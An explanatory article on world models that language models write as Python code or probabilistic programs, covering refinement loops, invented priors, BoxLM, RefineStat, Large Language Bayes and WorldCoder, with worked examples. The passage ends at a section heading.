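# World models that language models write as code and probabilistic programs

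## What it means to write a world model as a program

A world model is anything that predicts the next state or observation of an environment from the current situation and an action. The environment may be a board game, a table top in front of a robot, or a computer terminal. *Predictive Code Worlds* (2026), a method in which robot agents write small models of their own tasks, phrases the question as "after this action, what should the world look like?" Many world models are neural networks that learned to predict from large amounts of data. Since 2023, researchers have also had large language models, the systems behind chatbots, write the prediction rules as ordinary computer code. The result is called a code world model. *VisualPatchWorld* (2026) describes the advantages of such a program as being that people can inspect it, edit it, run it forward with little computation and check it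 against data.

AI safety researchers care about world models written as programs because proposals for guaranteed-safe AI base the argument that a system is safe on an explicit model of the world. People can read a program, and an algorithm can sometimes check it in full. But the argument holds only to the extent that the program the language model wrote matches the world.

### A grid with a locked door

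A simple example is a grid five squares wide and three high. A wall fills the fourth column, except for a locked door in the middle row. The agent (whatever chooses the actions) starts at the left end of the middle row, with a key in the square above it. The goal is the square to the right of the door.

The state is the set of facts that settle what can happen next: where the agent stands, whether it has the key, and whether the door is locked. There are five actions, four moves and "unlock". The transition function maps a state and an action to the next state:

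```python
def transition(state, action):
    pos, has_key, locked = state
    if action == "unlock":
        return pos, has_key, locked and not (has_key and pos == BESIDE_DOOR)
    new = (pos[0] + MOVES[action][0], pos[1] + MOVES[action][1])
    if new in WALLS or (new == DOOR and locked):
        new = pos                      # blocked: the agent stays put
    return new, has_key or new == KEY, locked
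```

The names in capitals describe the map. Entering the key's square picks up the key.

A reward function scores the outcome, here 1 for reaching the goal and 0 for anything else. *Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models* (Dainese, Alakuijala and colleagues, 2024), which introduced the term "code world model", combines the reward function and the function that predicts the next state into a single `step()` function. It returns the next state, the reward and whether the episode has ended.

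A planner is a search procedure that tries out actions inside the world model and picks the best. On this grid, a plain search through short action sequences finds "up, down, right, right, unlock, right, right" before the agent has touched the real door. Bigger problems need a method such as Monte Carlo tree search, which grows a tree of possible moves and spends more simulations on the promising branches.

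Without the test for the door in the sixth line of the function, the planner returns "right" four times, and the real agent walks into a locked door. The search can't detect this error because the model is its only source of information.

### The same rules in weights, in text and in code

A neural network can hold these rules in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Engineers record many transitions from the real grid, feed the network each state and action, and adjust the weights until the output matches the recorded next state. The trained network, called a neural predictor, may well predict that a locked door stops the agent, but no line in it states that rule. An inspector can examine its predictions and internal activity, and changing one rule usually requires more training. Ahmed, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2025) write in *Synthesizing world models for bilevel planning* that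 a learner can change one part of a program after a handful of new observations, which neural representations do not easily allow.

A language model can also serve as the simulator directly. The prompt describes the grid and the moves so far, and the model generates a sentence such as "the door is locked and the agent has not moved". *From Word to World* (2025) formalises this use, with the model generating both the next state and a yes-or-no signal of success. Each prediction requires running the network again. A reader can check the generated text and any reasoning that accompanies it, but neither is the rule that produced the prediction. The model may also answer the same question differently on another run.

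The distinction between these two is not sharp. The language models in *Qwen-AgentWorld* (Qwen Team, 2026) are neural predictors that work in text, trained on more than ten million recorded interactions to predict what a terminal, a web page or a phone screen will show next.

With a code world model, the language model writes the eight lines above once, and the Python interpreter computes every prediction after that. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, contrasts this with the usual approach, in which the language model simulates the world itself instead of building a simulation for later use. Dainese and colleagues found that running their programs was four to six orders of magnitude faster than querying a language model at each step.

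In this small case, one can inspect everything the program predicts. The grid has 13 squares that the agent could occupy, so there are at most 52 states and 260 pairs of a state and an action, and a laptop can list the program's prediction for every pair. But reading the code only shows what the program will predict, not whether the real door behaves that way. Somebody also had to decide to include `locked` in the state, and no transition function can be right if the state leaves that fact out.

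*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (Li, Wang et al., 2026), a survey of text-based world models, gives a sensible rule for choosing between code and a language model. Code suits environments whose dynamics are fixed and can be written down, such as game rules and software interfaces. It gives exact, repeatable transitions that others can verify, but each environment needs a new program. When the dynamics depend on common sense or on the web's many rare cases, nobody can write them down, so a language model has to predict the transitions directly.

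### Meta's CWM is something else

The name "code world model" can be confusing because Meta's FAIR CodeGen Team (2025), in *CWM*, also gave it to a neural network. That model, released in September 2025, is a language model with 32 billion parameters. Its training data included traces of more than 120 million Python functions, and each trace shows the program's local variables before and after every executed line. In the terms used for the grid, the action is a line of Python and the state is the contents of the variables.

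For Dainese and colleagues, a code world model is a program that predicts the world, while Meta's CWM is a network that predicts what a program will do. Li and colleagues therefore group CWM with the trained language models. Another system, called *Code World Model* (2026), is a hybrid in which a coding agent keeps the state of a visual world in code and a learned video model draws the pictures.

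### Random choices and conditioning

The function above is deterministic: the same state and action always give the same result. Real locks stick. A probabilistic program is a program with random choices, and two lines are enough to add them here, where `flip(p)` comes out true with probability `p`:

```python
worn  = flip(0.1)                     # is this lock worn out?
opens = flip(0.2 if worn else 0.9)    # does this turn of the key open it?
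```

The program defines a probability distribution over what may happen, and each run draws one outcome from it. Conditioning the program on observations means, in effect, keeping only the runs that agree with what the agent saw. Suppose the key fails twice on the same lock. Out of 1,000 imagined locks, 100 are worn, and 64 of those would fail twice (100 × 0.8 × 0.8). Of the 900 sound locks, only 9 would (900 × 0.1 × 0.1). The probability that this lock is worn therefore rises from 10 percent to 64/73, or about 88 percent. The agent never sees wear directly, which makes this a case of partial observability, where an agent sees only part of the state and has to infer the rest.

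The unknown can also be the program itself. Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, scored candidate descriptions of a video game's rules, θ, against the states *s* and actions *a* of actual play:

$$p(\theta \mid s, a) \propto p(s \mid \theta, a)\, p(\theta)$$

The right-hand side multiplies the probability of the observed states under those rules by how plausible the rules were beforehand. A deterministic program's support, the set of outcomes to which it gives a probability above zero, has only one member for each state and action, so a single lock that sticks unexpectedly brings the program's score to zero.

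Random choices remove the brittleness, but they can also hide the fact that a program is missing a rule. A program with no notion of keys could fit the same data tolerably by having doors open half the time. Something similar happened in *Combining Functional and Automata Synthesis to Discover Causal Reactive Programs* (Das, Tenenbaum and colleagues, 2023). When the system found no deterministic trigger for certain events, such as an enemy firing a rocket, it assigned an arbitrary random one. The resulting programs treated the events as random but did not recover their true probabilities.

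### The refinement loop

Language models rarely get a whole simulator right on the first attempt, so nearly every system wraps the writing in a refinement loop:

1. Propose. The language model reads a description of the environment, recorded transitions, or both, and writes a complete program.
2. Run. Ordinary software executes the program on each recorded state and action.
3. Compare. The same software sets each predicted next state beside the recorded one.
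4. Return the failures. An error message, or a wrong prediction next to the right answer, goes back into the prompt.
5. Repair. The language model rewrites the program, and the loop goes back to step 2.

The check on sampled transitions that a program must pass before anyone uses it is the acceptance test. Its usual measure is transition accuracy, the share of those transitions that the program reproduces correctly. Dainese and colleagues use a version with partial credit, giving a third of a point each for the next state *s′*, the reward *r* and the end-of-episode signal *d* (hats mark the program's predictions):

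$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \tfrac{1}{3}\big(\mathbf{1}[s'_i = \hat{s}'_i] + \mathbf{1}[r_i = \hat{r}_i] + \mathbf{1}[d_i = \hat{d}_i]\big)$$

A program that predicts every next state wrongly can still score two thirds on this measure if rewards are rare and episodes are long. The loop ends when the program matches all the data or the budget runs out. If the budget runs out first, the loop returns the best program found so far, even though it has known errors.

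*WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent* (Tang, Key and Ellis, 2024) shows the successive programs from one run in a grid game where the agent must unlock a door and pick up a box. The first program covered only turning left and right, because the agent's random actions had done nothing else. The language model then added a rule that let the agent move forward through doors but not walls. The planner sent the agent toward the locked door, and the agent stayed where it was. After that transition was added to the data, the model wrote a program that checked whether a door's state was "locked". In a later program, it guessed that the key changes the state to "unlocked". The game calls this state "open", and the model corrected the error after another round of data.

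Each of these repairs needed a transition that exposed the error. In the small grid above, the program without the door test disagrees with the correct one on only 4 of the 260 pairs, so it would score about 98 percent on an evaluation that sampled the pairs evenly.

Repair is also difficult in practice because rewriting a long program can break parts that worked. *CASSANDRA* (2026) splits the generated code into separate functions for the effects of actions, changes that happen regardless of the action, and the conditions under which an action is valid. The language model can then revise one function with less text in its context.

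### Program learners before language models

Researchers were learning world models as sets of readable rules before language models could write code. *Schema Networks* (Kansky, Silver and colleagues, 2017) learned local rules of cause and effect for variants of the arcade game Breakout. Each rule lists conditions on an object and its neighbours that together produce some attribute at the next time step, and several rules may each produce the same attribute. Finding the simplest set of rules that fits the data is NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm does it in polynomial time, so the paper used a greedy method that adds one rule at a time. The method needed a vision system to supply the objects, and data in which the same situation never led to two different outcomes.

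EMPA, the game-playing agent of Tsividis and colleagues, kept the search manageable by writing its rules in a small language made for describing video games. Even so, games with ten classes of object have more than 3.6 × 10^37 possible descriptions in that language. On 79 of 90 games, EMPA's learning efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's. But the language could describe little beyond what happens when two objects collide.

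AutumnSynth, a system by Das and colleagues, could also invent hidden variables, such as a count of collected coins that the screen never shows. It found programs for 27 of 30 small grid worlds and 21 of 27 games from the EMPA collection. This took two minutes for some worlds, up to 13 hours for others, and 38.8 hours for one of the EMPA games. Much of that time was spent on search. The algorithm added a hidden variable only after it had tried every trigger it could express and found that none worked. The EMPA games also required adjusting the search by hand.

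Ahmed and colleagues say that all program synthesis shares one problem, the amount of search it requires. A narrow language reduces the number of candidate programs, but the learner then needs another language for the next domain. Language models write programs without enumerating candidates. Ahmed and colleagues describe them as amortized search, in which training on enormous amounts of existing text and code replaces a fresh search for each problem, so the programs can be in a general language like Python.

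A program can fit its input recording and still fail on new ones, and more efficient search does not fix this. On a world called Magnets, AutumnSynth wrote a program that reproduced its input recording exactly but stayed correct for only 23.9 percent of the length of new recordings, on average. The input did not show one kind of diagonal motion. Adding a second recording raised the figure to 100 percent, while a game about collecting coins needed seven recordings. Das and colleagues knew what to record next because they could compare the output with the true program.

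## Probabilistic programs written from a description in words

AutumnSynth and the refinement loop start from recordings that a program has to reproduce. Often there is no recording, only a few sentences describing a situation and a question about what will probably happen. Whatever the description leaves out has to come from general knowledge. Language models have absorbed a lot of that knowledge, and several research groups have had them write it as probabilistic programs. The answer can then be exactly right given the program, even though the program contains numbers that nobody measured.

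### From a sentence to a query

In *From Word Models to World Models*, Wong, Grand and colleagues (2023) proposed using a language model to translate English into code in a probabilistic programming language, and an inference engine, which is ordinary software, to run the code and compute the answer. They used Codex, an OpenAI model trained on source code, and Church, a probabilistic language based on Scheme. They aimed to develop a theory of how language informs human thought, but their design also produces a readable program for each answer.

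The first example is a tug-of-war tournament. People wrote its world model, a program in which each player has a strength, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 50 and standard deviation 20, and a laziness between 0 and 1, which sets how likely the player is to slack off in a given match. The prompt to Codex contained this program, a few sample translations and the new sentence to translate.

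The story is that Josh beat Lio, then beat Alex, and then beat the two of them pulling together. A newcomer, Gabe, might face Josh next. In outline, the translation is three conditions and a query:

```scheme
(condition (won-against '(josh) '(lio)))
(condition (won-against '(josh) '(alex)))
(condition (not (won-against '(lio alex) '(josh))))
(query     (won-against '(gabe) '(josh)))
```

Church conditions on the story by rejection sampling. It simulates the three matches with random traits for all the players and discards every draw that contradicts the story. It then simulates Gabe pulling against Josh in the remaining draws. With 1,000 samples, Gabe's chance of winning came to 23.9 percent.

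Next in the story, Gabe beats Josh in an upset. If the speaker adds that Josh tends to slack off, the estimate of Gabe's strength goes down, and if the speaker instead adds that Josh is rarely lazy, it goes up. Both changes follow from conditioning the same program on one more sentence, without anyone having written a rule for them.

Some of the translations contain numbers that the speaker never gave. Codex turned "pretty strong" into a strength above 60 and "real slackers" into a laziness above 0.9. Wong and colleagues call such choices arbitrary, though they find the values reasonable. They also call the mean of 50 and standard deviation of 20 in their bell curve for strength arbitrary. Under that curve, 31 percent of players have a strength above 60 and 16 percent have a strength above 70, and "pretty strong" could describe either group.

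The translation also drops anything the program cannot represent. The original sentence about Lio and Alex begins "Even working as a team", which hints that they coordinated well, but the tug-of-war model has no variable for coordination. Programs written by people also leave things out. The paper's family-tree program appears to cap the number of children at three, so a sentence about a fourth child would fall outside its support, and rejection sampling would discard every draw.

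The 2023 paper is a proposal with small demonstrations. It does not measure how often the translations go wrong.

### One invented number

A smaller version of the tug-of-war model shows how much such constants can matter. A player is strong with probability 0.3. Strong players win 80 percent of their matches, and everybody else wins 50 percent. The player in question has won twice:

$$P(\text{strong} \mid \text{two wins}) = \frac{0.3 \times 0.8^2}{0.3 \times 0.8^2 + 0.7 \times 0.5^2} = \frac{0.192}{0.367} \approx 0.52$$

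Suppose the language model had written 0.1 as the prior instead of 0.3. Then the same calculation gives 0.064/0.289, or about 0.22.

Inference is exact in both programs, but one answers yes and the other no when asked whether this player is probably strong. The answers differ only because of a constant that the language model invented, since the description didn't specify how common strong players are.

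More matches would reduce the effect of the prior. Each further win multiplies the odds by 1.6 (0.8 divided by 0.5), so after ten straight wins the two programs give 0.98 and 0.92. The prior matters most when evidence is scarce, which is also when people most need a language model to supply missing information.

### A new program for each situation

Wong, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Modeling Open-World Cognition as On-Demand Synthesis of Probabilistic Models*, gave the language model the job of writing the world model too. Their Model Synthesis Architecture produces a fresh program for every situation in WebPPL, a probabilistic language based on JavaScript. Llama-3.1-70B, an open language model from Meta, did all the writing:

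1. It translates the observations and questions into code. This code calls functions that don't exist yet, such as `pulled_muscle_in_shoulder_in_match`.
2. It describes the background in English: which variables matter, how they vary, and which depend on which. It writes eight versions. The same language model, prompted as a judge, scores them, and the best one goes forward.
3. It writes a WebPPL program that follows the chosen description and defines the missing functions.
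4. WebPPL runs rejection sampling on the result.

The design allows several candidates at every stage, but the experiments sampled only one translation and one program per run. The only test of the finished program was whether it compiled and returned answers.

One of the published programs models a story about Kay, who won a match but pulled a shoulder muscle that limited her pulling from then on. The language model set the probability that an athlete pulls a shoulder muscle in any given match to 0.05, and an injured athlete's strength to 0.7 times the usual. Neither number is in the story. The 0.7 directly affects the prediction for Kay's next match. The 0.05 matters mostly for the other athletes, because it affects how probable an unreported injury is as the explanation for a loss.

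Wong and colleagues tested the system by comparing its answers with people's. They wrote short stories about tug-of-war, canoe racing and biathlon, each with eight questions about the athletes' strength, their effort or accuracy in one match, and who would win next. People gave five guesses per question to express uncertainty. In the first experiment, 78 people read backgrounds that explained how the variables interact. In the second, 80 people read backgrounds that named the variables without explaining their interactions. In the third, 20 people added a "sports commentary" with some new fact, such as an energy drink or a bad night's sleep, and another 20 judged the extended stories.

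The baselines were the same Llama model answering directly, that model reasoning in words first, and, in the first two experiments, a program the researchers wrote by hand for each sport. The generated programs agreed with people about as well as one random half of the participants agreed with the other half. They fitted human judgements better than the language model alone did in canoe racing, and about as well in biathlon. Their advantage was largest in the third experiment. Zhang, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Using Probabilistic Programs to Train Inductive Reasoning in Large Language Models*, report that the programs had an overall R² of 0.769 with human judgements, where 1 is a perfect linear fit. A much smaller language model answering directly reached 0.509.

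The language model typically overreacted to surprises. In one canoe story, athlete A's teams usually beat athlete C's but lost once. People judged C to be rather weak, while Llama rated C as particularly strong and expected C to win the next race against A. A program with explicit priors weighs the one odd result against all the others, which is a good reason to leave the inference to an engine.

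The third experiment is weaker evidence about omitted variables than its design suggests. It is the only one in which a story introduced something new, and the researchers picked just nine of 81 comments, keeping those about a single athlete and a single fact and leaving out general ones such as rain. The system also had trouble modeling how an injury affects later matches until the researchers added an example of ordering events in time to the prompt. They report that the programs stuck too closely to the prompt's examples and varied too little. Some of the "general knowledge" in a generated program may therefore come from whoever wrote the prompt.

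### When there are data to fit

Statisticians routinely test whether a model is wrong by checking how well it predicts data. Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, automated this with a system called BoxLM. The system prompts GPT-4 to propose several programs in PyMC, a probabilistic programming library for Python. PyMC fits each program to the data. GPT-4 then acts as a critic. It receives the best programs, their scores, and their predicted means and variances, and writes advice for the next round.

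On six time series, BoxLM roughly matched the Automatic Statistician, an older system that searches a hand-built language of models. BoxLM did much better on airline passengers (a mean absolute error of 0.07 against 0.19) and much worse on beer sales (0.22 against 0.06). When the researchers gave BoxLM more building blocks, its error on beer sales fell to 0.07. BoxLM therefore shared the older system's main limitation, its reliance on a language that people had to design in advance. N-BEATS, a neural predictor, had the lowest error on three of the six series.

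Most probabilistic programs written by small language models don't run. *RefineStat* (Kanda, Ugare and Misailovic, 2025), which worked with open models of up to 8 billion parameters, checks each statement as the model writes it. The statement has to parse, use a distribution that exists, name its parameters correctly, refer only to variables already defined, and give values of the right type and in the legal range. If it fails, the model writes it again. This raised the share of programs that ran from about 10 percent to between 45 and 50 percent, while enforcing only Python's grammar gave 21 percent.

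These checks catch illegal code, but a wrong model is often legal. For example, Kanda and colleagues describe a program that uses a variance where PyMC expects a standard deviation. Both are positive numbers, so the program can pass every check and still specify the wrong amount of noise.

Programs that run then face seven diagnostics, and RefineStat keeps those that pass at least five. If a program fails, the language model rewrites the part that links the unknowns to the data, and after two such attempts the priors as well. Among the accepted programs, the system returns the one that best predicts held-out data, measured by

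$$\text{ELPD} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log p(y_i \mid y_{-i})$$

The score measures how well the program predicts each data point *y<sub>i</sub>* after seeing all the others, and a higher score is better. The table compares the scores with those of expert-written programs. RefineStat's column shows results with a distilled DeepSeek model with 7 billion parameters.

| Data | Expert | BoxLM (GPT-4) | RefineStat | OpenAI o3 |
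|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coaching in eight schools | −30.70 | −30.42 | −30.68 | −30.74 |
| Length of dugongs by age | 22.43 | 23.40 | 8.35 | 22.83 |
| Peregrine falcon counts | −112.60 | −173.11 | −114.29 | −133.29 |
| Deaths in heart surgery | −39.73 | −38.03 | −46.51 | −38.73 |
| Simulated Poisson process | −26.53 | not tested | −23.39 | −34.95 |

Averaged over the 27 animals in the dugong data, the expert's program gave a held-out measurement about 1.7 times the probability density that RefineStat's program did. The paper, though, calls RefineStat's result slightly lower than the others.

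The falcon row is the most useful one for judging the diagnostics. With Llama-3-8B and with Qwen's 7-billion-parameter coding model, RefineStat wrote falcon programs that passed all seven diagnostics but scored about −173, some 60 points below the expert's program. A badly chosen model can pass because five of the diagnostics check whether the sampling algorithm explored the program's posterior properly, one checks whether the estimate of the ELPD is reliable, and the last checks whether the ELPD is finite. The score of −173 looks bad only in comparison with the score of the expert's program, which shows that a much better model of the same falcons existed.

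A predictive score can also reward the wrong thing. The paper prints three programs for a dataset of yearly counts to show how refinement explores new structures. The second one is meant to predict the count *C*, but its formula for the prediction contains *C* itself:

$$\hat{C} = (\alpha + \beta t + \gamma t^2)\,C + \sigma N$$

Here *t* is the year, *N* is another column of the data, and σ is also the size of the noise around the prediction. If α is 1, β and γ are 0 and σ is close to 0, the program predicts every count almost perfectly, because it is already given those counts. The third program predicts *N* instead of *C*, so its ELPD isn't comparable with that of the first. Kanda and colleagues present both as legitimate new structures. Someone who reads the code with the question in mind would probably reject them.

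### Averaging over many programs

If one program may contain a bad guess, an obvious remedy is to write a thousand. Domke (2025), in *Large Language Bayes*, had Llama-3.3-70B write 1,024 programs for most of its test problems, in the probabilistic language Stan, and combined their answers:

$$p(z \mid x, t) \approx \sum_{n} w_n\, p(z \mid x, m_n), \qquad w_n \propto p(x \mid m_n)$$

Here *t* is the description, *x* the data, *z* the quantity to predict and *m<sub>n</sub>* the *n*th program. The weight *w<sub>n</sub>* is proportional to the marginal likelihood, the probability that the program assigns to the data before being conditioned on them.

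In one test, a user recorded whether it rained on each of 22 days and wanted a forecast for the next day. It rained on 8 days, including the last three. Of the 1,024 programs, 960 compiled and ran. Many treated the days as independent and gave a chance of rain near the base rate of 0.36. Others used the fact that one day's weather tended to match the next day's, which happened 67 percent of the time. The unweighted average of all the programs' forecasts was 0.573. The weighted average was 0.793, because most of the weight went to one program that let the weather depend on several previous days.

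This shows that the choice of program can change a forecast a lot, even with the same description and data. Only a few programs may end up affecting the result. In a polling problem, one program got essentially all the weight, and the result was not obviously better than a plain average. A problem about the density of gold along a rod was harder. The language model wrote 16,384 programs, of which 71 worked with the larger dataset, and one of those got almost all the weight. In this case, the weighted answer was clearly better than the plain average.

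Averaging cannot add a variable that none of the programs contain. According to Domke's analysis, the language model also has to propose a broad range of programs, because the method needs very many samples if good programs are rare among the proposals. *Stacking-Based Weighting for Large Language Bayes in M-Open Settings* (2026) objects that this kind of weighting relies on at least one candidate being adequate, and combines the programs by a different method called stacking. Computing the marginal likelihood exactly is usually infeasible, so the implementation uses a bound on it. *Large Language Bayes Is Not Reparameterisation-Invariant* (2026) finds that the resulting weights can therefore depend on how a program expresses a model, even when the alternatives are equivalent.

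When data are scarce, the weights also do little to correct an invented prior. The two programs for the player with two wins have marginal likelihoods of 0.367 and 0.289, the denominators computed earlier, so they get weights of 56 and 44 percent, and the combined answer is 0.39. A single program with a prior of 0.2, the average of the two invented priors, gives exactly the same answer. A program in which every player is strong would have a marginal likelihood of 0.64 and would get more weight than either, since one player's two wins contain almost no information about how many players are strong.

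### Checking a program without data

When there are no data, the Model Synthesis Architecture relies on the language model's own scores to choose variables. Those scores may catch careless descriptions, but a model that omits a variable when writing may well fail to detect the omission when scoring. Agreement with people is a partial outside check, and it suits Wong and colleagues' aim of developing a theory of human thought. But the athletes in their stories are fictional, so there is no correct answer about Kay's strength, and people can leave out the same variable as the program.

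Zhang and colleagues went further and treated the answers of such programs as correct. They had language models write 14,912 scenarios with matching programs, then trained small language models to reproduce the programs' answers. The trained models' R² with human judgements was 0.775, and their confidence became more accurate on several standard tests, so the programs' answers evidently carry useful information. But they also found that Gemini 3.1 Pro, a far stronger model, matched the programs worse than Llama-3-8B did without this training. Gemini may be bad at this sort of inference, or it may have assumed different priors from those in the programs. We can't tell which from an error score that treats the programs as correct. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their training data are only as good as the programs' fit to the scenarios, and suggest stronger automatic checks and human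 audits.

Statisticians can check a program without data by using a prior predictive check, in which they run the program before conditioning it on anything and see whether the simulated outcomes look possible. The small player model fails this check because it leaves out the opponent. With 30 percent strong players, its average player wins 59 percent of matches (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.5). If the players only play each other, the average has to be 50 percent, because every match has a winner and a loser. Changing the prior to 0.1 only lowers the figure to 53 percent.

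More wins would not have revealed this. Suppose the player's ten straight wins all came against opponents anyone could beat. Those wins are no evidence of strength, so the probability that the player is strong should still be 0.3, but the program without opponents gives 0.98. More data reduce the effect of a bad prior, but they can make a program with a missing variable more confident in a wrong answer. The hand-written tug-of-war model avoids this problem by comparing the strengths of both teams.

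Kanda and colleagues left prior predictive checks out of RefineStat because these checks often need manual inspection and knowledge of the subject. In the player model, the program calculates the 59 percent, but somebody has to know that this figure can't be right. A language model could perhaps recognize that too, and the calculation at least is easy to automate.

An easier way to test invented constants is to change them and see whether the conclusion changes. After two wins, the player is probably strong only if the prior is above 0.28, so the conclusion depends on whether more than 28 percent of players are in fact strong. A safety argument that relies on a generated program would need an answer, from a source other than the language model, to every such question that could change its conclusion.

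Answering even this question takes a fair amount of data. If 30 percent of players are strong, the simple model predicts that 36.7 percent of all players will win their first two matches. If 10 percent are strong, it predicts 28.9 percent. Telling these two cases apart with reasonable confidence would take the records of roughly 150 players. An agent that acts in its environment can gather such records itself, and systems like POMDP Coder learn their probabilistic programs from that kind of experience.

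## WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS, which write one Python simulator

WorldCoder and GIF-MCTS both have a language model write a whole simulator in Python for a planner to search in. WorldCoder, the system by Tang and colleagues that learned about a locked door by walking into it, gathers its own records and uses its unfinished world model to decide what to try next. GIF-MCTS, by Dainese and colleagues, starts from a fixed set of recordings and searches more widely for a program that reproduces them. The two groups developed the idea independently, and both presented their systems in 2024 at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference.

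WorldCoder used GPT-4, and GIF-MCTS used Llama 3 70B and GPT-4 Turbo. Newer language models have long surpassed all three, so the success rates from 2024 are a poor guide to what the same methods would achieve now. The more lasting lessons are about how to choose among programs that fit the data and how misleading a program's score can be.

### Two constraints on a program

WorldCoder represents the state as a set of objects with names, positions and other properties. Its goal is a phrase in English, such as "pick up the red box". GPT-4 writes a transition function *T̂* and a reward function *R̂* for that goal, and together they have to satisfy two constraints. One is that they reproduce every transition in the recorded data *D*:

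$$\forall (s,a,r,s',d)\in D:\quad \hat T(s,a)=s' \;\text{ and }\; \hat R(s,a,s')=(r,d)$$

The other, which Tang and colleagues call optimism, is that some plan inside the program reaches a reward from the state *s*<sub>0</sub> in which the episode began:

$$\exists\, a_1,\dots,a_\ell:\quad \hat T(s_{i-1},a_i)=s_i \text{ for every } i, \;\text{ and }\; \hat R(s_{\ell-1},a_\ell,s_\ell)=(r,1) \text{ with } r>0$$

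The 1 means that the episode ends there.

In the small grid with the locked door, the agent may not yet have tried "unlock" beside the door with the key in hand. A program in which "unlock" does nothing then fits all the data. But no plan inside that program gets past the door, so it violates optimism, and the language model has to write another program, perhaps one in which the key opens the door. The planner then finds a plan that uses the key, and the agent tries it.

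The agent's plan either reaches the goal or exposes a transition that the program predicts incorrectly, which the refinement loop can then use to correct the program. Without optimism, the agent depends on random actions to find such transitions. The shortest solution to the grid takes seven actions, and an agent choosing randomly among five actions would perform that sequence on average once in 78,125 attempts.

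Tang and colleagues prove a limit on how long this can go on:

$$\text{actions needed} \le \text{diameter} \times (K+1)$$

The diameter is the number of actions on the shortest route between the two states that are farthest apart. *K* is the size of the largest set of transitions in which each one is informative, meaning that some candidate program fits all the others but gets that one wrong. The proof assumes that the environment is deterministic, the planner is optimal, the true rules are among the candidates, and the agent gets a program that satisfies both constraints whenever it needs one.

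The limit is much weaker for Python than it looks. A Python program can include an exception for any single state and action, so every transition is informative in this sense, and *K* is at least 260 for the small grid. The diameter is also infinite if some steps are irreversible, such as permanently unlocking a door. WorldCoder learns quickly because GPT-4 tends to write short, general rules that resemble the real ones, and the theorem doesn't cover that tendency.

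### Choosing which program to repair

GPT-4 may need many attempts to satisfy both constraints. Each repair produces another program, and the system has to pick one to send back to GPT-4. The program with the highest score isn't always the best one to send, because it may contain a mistake that GPT-4 keeps failing to fix.

WorldCoder makes this choice with a method called REx. It scores a program by the share of recorded transitions and optimism checks that it passes, and gives no credit for optimism until the program fits every transition. The original version then uses Thompson sampling, a standard way to divide attempts between options with unknown odds. In the form that Dainese and colleagues re-implemented, a program that passes a share *r* of its tests gets the distribution

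$$\text{Beta}\big(1+5r,\; 1+5(1-r)\big)$$

The system draws one random number from each program's distribution and repairs the program with the highest draw. If one program passes 80 percent of its tests and another passes 40 percent, the weaker one gets the higher draw 12 percent of the time. If each failed repair adds 1 to the second parameter of that program's distribution, four failures on the stronger program raise the weaker one's chance to 45 percent. The system therefore gradually moves away from a promising program that it can't improve.

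### Results in grids and a simulated household

Tang and colleagues tested WorldCoder in three settings. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets, WorldCoder built a working model from its first 50 actions. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and error, needed more than a million steps to learn levels with two boxes. ReAct, an agent whose language model reasons in words before each action, solved 15 percent of basic levels.

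WorldCoder used about 400,000 tokens, which cost $15, to write the Sokoban program. It could then act for any number of steps without querying the language model again, whereas ReAct queries the model at every step. WorldCoder couldn't solve levels with five or more boxes, a failure that Tang and colleagues attribute to the planner.

The count of 50 actions leaves out what GPT-4 had already learned about Sokoban in training. Tang and colleagues say this knowledge is almost surely an important reason WorldCoder learned so quickly. To test how much depended on it, they added a pair of teleporters that stop working when a box blocks one of them. WorldCoder learned this rule too and used the teleporters to finish levels faster. The test shows that the system can learn a modified version of a famous game, which is easier than learning a game nobody has written about.

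The strongest evidence for optimism comes from Minigrid, a collection of grid games with keys, doors and boxes. In the game where the agent must unlock a door and pick up a box, WorldCoder learned a sufficient model in at most 100 actions, but failed without the optimism constraint. PPO, a widely used deep reinforcement-learning algorithm, received the same list of objects but had not solved the game after 300 million steps. It learned most of the other Minigrid games in 10,000 to 100,000 steps.

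Optimism also helped when the rules stayed the same and only the goal changed. In one comparison, Tang and colleagues dropped the optimism constraint and asked GPT-4 for a new reward function whenever a new goal arrived, which worked surprisingly badly. With the constraint, WorldCoder sent any reward function that no plan could satisfy back for repair before the agent took a step.

The third setting was AlfWorld, a household simulator in which a robot fetches, heats and cools objects. The agent usually completed its task in the first episode, after around 20 exploratory steps, and its program grew to more than 250 lines. Here the planner also needed a partial reward for states and actions whose text description shared words with the goal. Without optimism, the agent earned no reward on any task. All three settings are tidy symbolic worlds. WorldCoder later failed on Atari games in the experiments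 for PoE-World, a method that combines many small programs.

### Inventing a path to reward

By design, optimism favors programs that invent a path to reward. Until the agent has received a reward, the language model has to make up both the reward and a way to get it. In the run with the door and the box, GPT-4 guessed that the agent picks up objects from its own square, so the planner tried to move the agent onto the key, which blocked it. GPT-4 then correctly guessed that the agent can also pick up an object in front of it.

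The constraint doesn't rule out a bad guess that fits the same data as a good one. A program in which the door opens after three bumps satisfies it, as does one in which the key works, as long as the agent hasn't tried bumping the door three times. If the goal is unreachable, the correct program violates the constraint, so the system has to keep replacing it with incorrect ones.

For a game-playing agent this is mostly fine, since acting on a false rule exposes it. But the agent only tests the rules that its plans use. The final Minigrid program in the published run succeeded at its task and still contains several errors:

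- The agent can pick up anything except a door or a wall, so it could carry off a goal square or a pool of lava.
- Lava stops the agent like a wall. In the Minigrid games that have lava, stepping into it ends the episode.
- Using the "toggle" action on a door with empty hands crashes the program, because the code looks up the colour of a key that isn't there.

None of this mattered in a game without lava or goal squares. The published AlfWorld program has a more obvious fault, which is that its "heat" action calls a function containing only a comment that assumes a "similar implementation as before". The function returns nothing, so the program predicts no state after an egg is heated. The program also contains a complete heating function but never calls it.

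A careful reader can find these errors in a few minutes, which supports writing world models as code. The errors also show what the two constraints don't check. If someone uses such a program as evidence that a system is safe, an agent may not have tested the program's invented rules first.

A safety argument would need something closer to the reverse of optimism, such as asking the language model for a program that fits all the data and contains a path to harm. If it can write one, the data don't yet rule out that harm, and someone should collect the transition that would. A failed attempt would prove less, because the language model may have missed the right program.

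### Searching a tree of programs

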